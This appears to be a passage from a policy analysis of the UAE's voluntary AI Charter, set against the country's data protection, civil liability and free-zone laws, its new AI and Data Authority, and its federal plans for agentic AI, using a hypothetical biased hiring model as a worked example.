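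The evidence that consultants use the Charter is firmer. *The future of AI governance*, a white paper from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, aims to turn the principles into practical steps. KPMG's *The future of AI governance executive summary* offers an interpretation of each principle for a company's strategy, operations and management of AI systems. It presents this work as preparation for future regulation. That is sensible, because a company that expects the government to make human oversight compulsory may find it cheaper to design for it now than to rebuild its systems later.

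KPMG has a commercial interest in this advice. The summary recommends combining the principles with the firm's own Trusted AI Framework, so clients who take the Charter seriously might buy KPMG's services. The paper is good evidence that a large consultancy expects demand for help with the Charter, but much weaker evidence that companies have changed how they build or use AI.

### Ethicswashing and the case for flexibility

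Critics of voluntary principles often use the word "ethicswashing", by analogy with greenwashing. It means making ethical declarations to gain a good reputation, or to put off stricter rules, without changing practice. Albous and colleagues raise this concern about the Gulf as a whole.

Their study analyses the national AI strategies that the six Gulf Cooperation Council states published between 2018 and 2024, alongside related laws, policy statements and news reports. Two of the three researchers coded the material separately and reached a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers describe the region's approach as "soft regulation", which relies on strategies and ethical principles more than on binding rules. In 2024 the number of new AI governance documents in the Gulf rose to four, while governments added only one AI provision to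 their laws.

The study is less informative about how seriously governments take their principles. The researchers counted a principle as present wherever a strategy discussed it, whether in a title, a statement of fact or a commitment. They then scored each principle's rarity as ln(6/n), where n is the number of strategies, out of six, that mention it. Privacy appears in all six and scores zero, while benefit to humanity appears only in Qatar's and scores about 1.79. A low score therefore means that many governments mention a principle, not that they neglect it.

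Of the six documents in the study, the UAE's is the AI Strategy, so the study bears on the Charter only indirectly. "Soft regulation" describes the Charter accurately. Ethicswashing is harder to establish because it concerns motives and conduct, and Albous and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not capture what happens in practice. Some official statements show an interest in reputation. The Charter's expected outcomes include a better place in global rankings, and Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, said of the Stance policy that such policies would strengthen trust with the UAE's strategic partners. But wanting a good reputation is not dishonest in itself, and the UAE does not rely on declarations alone, since it also has binding laws that apply to AI.

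The government argues for a light approach because AI changes quickly and the country needs investment. The Stance policy calls AI a "continually evolving field" and aims for an "innovation-friendly ecosystem". The point about rapid change is a good one, since a detailed law written for chatbots in 2024 might fit AI agents badly, whereas a general principle of human oversight applies to both. Albous and colleagues accept that the soft approach helps innovation move quickly. The OECD also recommends an "agile policy environment" and rules that specify outcomes while leaving organisations some freedom in how to achieve them.

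The OECD combines flexibility with regular follow-up. One of its committees must report on how governments are carrying out its AI Recommendation, which was revised in 2023 and 2024. The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The Charter has no review date, and no body is assigned to report on it. A need for flexibility can justify leaving out detailed rules, but it is also a reason for more frequent reviews.

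Other critics focus on independent oversight. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP, 2026) rates 90 countries in five tiers by how well their AI governance matches democratic values. Ray and colleagues report that the UAE is in the fourth tier, with weak independent oversight and no laws on algorithmic transparency. The rating covers the whole country, not the Charter specifically. Ray and colleagues, whose study had Google's support, see real advantages in the speed of UAE institutions but find that it leaves fewer opportunities for public debate and independent scrutiny. The government can reply that quick decisions also allow quick corrections, but that depends on someone finding the fault and being free to report it.

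Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: United Arab Emirates* describes "severe restrictions" on free expression, association and assembly. It also accuses the government of using global events to improve its image while preventing scrutiny of its human rights record. The accusation is not about AI ethics, but the restrictions matter for any voluntary code because, where no regulator enforces a principle, the pressure to follow it has to come from journalists, campaigners, customers and employees who can point out a breach in public. The Stance policy calls for "open dialogue and constant consultations" between government, business and civil organisations. Albous and colleagues found that the UAE does involve companies and universities in AI policy, but that civil society has only a limited role across the Gulf.

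## The binding laws and institutions around the Charter

The UAE has no general AI statute as of late 2026. The law firms HSF Kramer and CMS report that none is in force, and the AI measures the Cabinet approved in November 2026 were a strategy, a computing platform and an addition to the government's purchasing policies. Binding rules on the Charter's subjects come from laws on data, liability and computer crime, the financial free zones, and sector regulators.

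Lawyers disagree about whether a general AI law is coming. CMS's entry for forthcoming AI legislation reads "Not at present", while Alkhaja, Jayousi and colleagues (2026), in *Doing Business In*, anticipate broad legislation "in the near term" but cite no bill or date. In 2024, White & Case already expected further regulation. AI may help write any such law, since the government announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to draft and amend legislation.

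A 2018 statute on "projects of future nature" allows the Cabinet to license projects that existing law does not cover. Latham & Watkins explain that the Cabinet can grant interim licences and temporary exemptions, so that a pilot can run while officials draft permanent rules.

Some sectors already have more precise requirements than the Charter's. According to Latham & Watkins, the Dubai Health Authority's AI policy requires independent validation, a risk assessment and clear disclosure of what a system does, and says AI must support clinical decisions, not replace them. If a Dubai hospital's scanning software missed tumours, the hospital would therefore have to answer questions about testing and the doctor's role that the Charter does not settle. A 2023 Dubai law also bans autonomous vehicles from the emirate's roads without a licence from the transport authority and can make operators liable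 for damage.

### A biased hiring model at a Dubai company

Suppose an employer scores job applications with a model trained on its past hiring decisions, and the model marks down applicants of one nationality. The Charter's principles include action against algorithmic bias and human oversight to correct it, but the Charter gives a rejected applicant no right to either. The applicant's options depend on who the employer is.

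An ordinary Dubai company outside the financial free zones must follow the federal data protection law. Article 18 of the UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021) gives people a right to object to decisions resulting from automated processing, particularly those with legal or harmful effects. The law's definition of automated processing includes systems that run with "limited human supervision", so a company that uses a model to rank job applicants could not easily avoid the article by having a recruiter skim the ranking.

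The right to object does not apply if a contract between the two sides provides for automated processing, if another law requires it, or if the person has consented in advance. An applicant might therefore lose the right by ticking a consent box on the application form. But Article 18 also requires the company to have a human take part in reviewing an automated decision if the person asks, and the exceptions do not mention that duty. An applicant who ticked the box could probably still ask for this review, although the article does not require the reviewer to give reasons or change the result.

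Proving the bias would be harder. Article 13 entitles the applicant to ask, free of charge, about decisions the company made by automated processing, but not about the reasoning behind them or other people's results. If the model shortlists 40 of 200 applicants from one country and 10 of 200 equally qualified applicants from another, a single applicant can't see the gap, although the company can.

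The law requires an impact assessment before a company uses automated processing for systematic assessments that seriously affect people. However, the impact assessment only has to cover risks to privacy and confidentiality, and a model can discriminate without exposing anyone's data. The applicant could also rely on Article 5, which requires "fair" processing but does not define fairness.

These rights have had little practical force so far. The law was issued in September 2021 and took effect on 2 January 2022. The Cabinet was supposed to issue executive regulations, the detailed rules for applying the law, within six months of its issue. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) reports that they had not appeared by 15 June 2026, more than four years after that deadline. Article 29 gives companies six months from the date of the regulations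 to comply, so an employer can argue that this period has not begun. The law also leaves the list of violations and penalties to a separate Cabinet decision.

Enforcement has also lacked a working regulator. Under Article 24, complaints go to the UAE Data Office, established by the UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law No. (44) of 2021* (2021). Alkhaja and colleagues describe the office's legal powers to investigate, audit and fine, but Morgan Lewis reports that it never became fully operational. Its functions passed to the AI and Data Authority in June 2026.

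The applicant could also sue for damages. A new Civil Transactions Law, Federal Decree-Law No. 25 of 2025, replaced the 1985 civil code on 1 June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Examining the New UAE Civil Code* (2026) explains that a party that causes harm must remedy it, and compensation covers actual loss and lost profit that follow naturally from the harmful act. The law also recognises moral harm, such as damage to someone's reputation or social standing. A company cannot use its terms and conditions to exclude liability for a harmful act.

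The applicant would probably have to show that the biased score lost them the job, which is difficult. If 200 people applied for one post, most of them would have missed out under a fair system too. The new law also introduces a duty to negotiate in good faith, which might extend to recruitment. But a rejected applicant's main loss is the opportunity, and damages for breaking that duty exclude lost profit and lost opportunity unless the parties have agreed otherwise (ATB Legal, *New UAE Civil Code*, 2026).

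Two other changes in the law affect who would have to pay. Under the old code, judges could choose whether to hold an employer liable for a subordinate's harmful act. That liability is now mandatory where the subordinate acted in the course of their duties or because of them, which could cover a recruiter who relied on the biased scores. The law also creates a new liability for the "guardian" of a thing, meaning whoever actually controls it, and presumes that this is the owner. It is uncertain whether a hiring model counts as a thing. If it does, and a supplier runs it on its own servers, the company and the supplier may each argue that the other had control. HSF Kramer reports no relevant AI case law in the UAE.

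The cybercrime law, Federal Decree-Law No. 34 of 2021, would not help with the biased score. CMS describe it as creating liability for unauthorised access and misuse of data, so it would matter if someone broke into the recruitment system and copied the applications. The law does not refer to AI, but HSF Kramer note that it covers all forms of electronic information system. Latham & Watkins add that it requires IT systems to prevent the spread of false information and to have robust cybersecurity. On that reading, it covers false output and protection against attack, which are both missing from the Charter.

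Labour or anti-discrimination law would fit the complaint better than any of these, because the wrong is unequal treatment rather than careless handling of data. The applicant would need a rule that protects job applicants and covers nationality as well as race or ethnic origin. It would also matter whether the rule requires proof of intent, because a company that never told its model to consider nationality could deny intent even though the model had learned the pattern from old hiring decisions. The data protection law and the Civil Transactions Law do not settle these points, so they may not be the applicant's best route.

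### The same model at a DIFC firm

A firm in the DIFC is exempt from the federal data protection law because the DIFC has its own. The firm is also exempt from the Civil Transactions Law, which does cover companies in ordinary free zones, according to International Tax Review's *UAE Civil Transactions Law 2025*.

Article 38 of the DIFC's Data Protection Law of 2020 protects people against decisions that have legal or similarly serious consequences and are based "solely" on automated processing. HSF Kramer reports that a person can require a manual review of such a decision. The word "solely" makes this protection narrower than its federal counterpart. If a recruiter looks at an AI model's ranking of candidates and makes the final choice, the firm can argue that Article 38 does not apply.

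The DIFC's Regulation 10, on personal data in "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems", partly fills that gap. White & Case describe it as covering machine-based systems that process personal data and generate output from it, whether humans or the system itself defined the purpose. A tool that ranks applicants for a recruiter would probably count as semi-autonomous. The firm would then have to clearly tell users that it uses AI and describe the AI's purposes and principles, and the system's design would have to follow a set of binding principles. An applicant who uploads a CV to the firm's website is probably a user, so they would at least learn that a model was involved.

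The applicant would also have a working regulator to turn to. According to Morgan Lewis, the data protection commissioners in the DIFC and ADGM issue decisions, impose sanctions and publish guidance on how they interpret their rules. The firm does not mention a case about hiring software, so it is uncertain how the DIFC's commissioner would treat a model that is biased but handles data securely. Even so, the applicant seems more likely to get a human review in the DIFC than at a company a few streets outside it.

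### The same model at a federal ministry

The data protection law does not apply to federal ministries. Article 2 exempts government data and "governmental entities" that control or process personal data, so an applicant to a ministry would have no right under Article 18 to object or to ask for a human review. The exemption appears not to cover state-owned businesses, because the law's definition of an "establishment" includes companies that the federal or local government wholly owns. An applicant to one of these companies may have the rights in Article 18.

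The applicant could in principle claim damages. ATB Legal notes that the new rules on harmful acts expressly apply to legal persons as well as individuals. However, suing a ministry may involve other rules, and the applicant would face the same problem of proving loss. The applicant could also complain to the ministry, and public employment rules might provide an appeal.

The Charter and the AI Ethics Guide matter more for ministries than for private companies, because the main statute on automated decisions does not apply to ministries. The guide's advice on notice and appeals is close to what Article 18 of that statute offers, but whether a ministry follows the Charter or the guide depends on how the government supervises itself.

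### The AI and Data Authority

Since 14 June 2026 that supervision has belonged largely to the AI and Data Authority, which reports directly to the Cabinet. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority* lists the three bodies whose functions it took over:

- the AI Office
- the UAE Data Office
- the digital government sector of the telecoms regulator, the Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority

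Al Olama, the minister whose office launched the Charter, chairs the new authority. Its mandate includes leading the national AI strategy, proposing policies and legislation, setting standards for managing data and AI, and "ensuring compliance across federal entities". This mandate makes the authority the natural body to take responsibility for the Charter and the most likely to propose any general AI law. It could also turn the Charter's principles into standards that ministries have to meet. For the hiring model, for example, it could require a ministry to compare shortlisting rates by nationality before using the software and regularly afterwards.

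The announcement is less clear about private companies, since it mentions a compliance role only for federal entities. Morgan Lewis reports that businesses expect the authority to finish the data protection regulations and begin enforcing the law, but warns that AI and digital government could take priority over that work in the authority's early phase. It suggests that the authority learn from the commissioners in the DIFC and ADGM, which would also help companies that operate both inside and outside the free zones.

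The founding announcement does not mention the Charter. The government portal's page on the Charter, dated 30 June 2026, sixteen days after the announcement, still presented the twelve principles as policy. This suggests that the Charter remained policy after the merger, though an updated web page is much weaker evidence than a decision by the authority or the Cabinet.

The authority also has to promote the technology it supervises. MITSMR Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority* calls this a "dual mandate" and lists safeguards the authority will need to develop, including model audits, bias tests, procurement controls and procedures for escalating high-impact decisions. One advantage of combining the two jobs is that the people who write the standards will know how ministries use AI. But if a bias test would delay an important project, the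 authority has to choose between the test and its own deadline.

### AI agents in the federal government

The target set in April 2026 gives the government only two years to move half of its work to agentic AI. Al Olama repeated the target for services in October and again gave two years, which, taken literally, would move the end date from April to October 2028.

Later announcements have added detail to the programme. On 2 September the Cabinet approved an AI adviser for its own use, made up of 32 specialised assistants. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reports that the assistants will analyse policies and legislation, assess their likely impact, make recommendations and follow up on how ministers' decisions are carried out. By this account, ministers keep the final say, which fits the Charter's principle of human oversight.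 But the adviser is also meant to speed up decisions, which could leave ministers less time to question its recommendations.

In November the Cabinet reviewed plans for Mira, an agent that will let people request government services in their own language and words. Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet Approves Mira, the AI-Powered Government Concierge Agent for Streamlined Services* (2026) reports that it will be available from March 2027 and that all federal entities must connect their services to it. At the same meeting, ministers approved a strategy for agentic AI and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal entities will build and run their agents. If ministries share a hiring tool through FedAI, a bias in it could affect them all, although engineers could also correct it for all of them at once.

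The strategy contains many more figures than the Charter. It repeats the 50 per cent goal and commits the government to training 80,000 federal employees and running at least 90 per cent of its agentic systems on secure government infrastructure. It also aims to cut the time that government operations take by at least half and to improve the "quality and accuracy" of outputs by 90 per cent. The last target is hard to interpret, because an office that gets 95 cases in 100 right cannot raise that number by 90 per cent. It could, however, cut its errors by that much, from five in 100 to one in 200. None of these targets covers how many decisions a person should check or how quickly someone can get a wrong decision corrected.

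The most concrete oversight measure is a "control tower" for AI agents, which Al Olama described at a conference in Dubai in October. خليل (2026) reports in *عمر العلماء*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm, that the system covers agents used in federal services. It records their actions and how they reach decisions, so that both AI systems and employees can audit them continuously. This goes further than the Charter, which calls for oversight but does not provide for any records. An official could use the records to reconstruct why an agent refused a permit, and they could serve as evidence for a complaint.

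Auditing a log is still different from approving a decision before it takes effect. Al Olama's description does not specify which decisions need a person's approval, how many employees will audit the log or whether the public will see the results. Even if the tower covered recruitment, a log might not expose a biased hiring model. Each rejection might look reasonable by itself, and the auditors would find the pattern only by comparing results across nationalities.

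At the same event, Al Olama called for clear controls to stop autonomous systems from deciding to kill people or launch weapons, and urged governments to agree on firm commitments with dates. The minister's statements on this subject have been more specific than the Charter.

Officials do not appear to have cited the Charter when they presented the adviser, the control tower or Mira. Sheikh Mohammed's remarks on Mira were about convenience and saving people time. The Charter could still apply to these systems through government contracts, because the Cabinet also added a section on AI procurement to the federal financial policies in November. If that section required suppliers to meet the Charter's principles, a ministry could refuse to buy a hiring model whose supplier had not tested it for bias. Gulf News mentions the new section but does not describe its terms.
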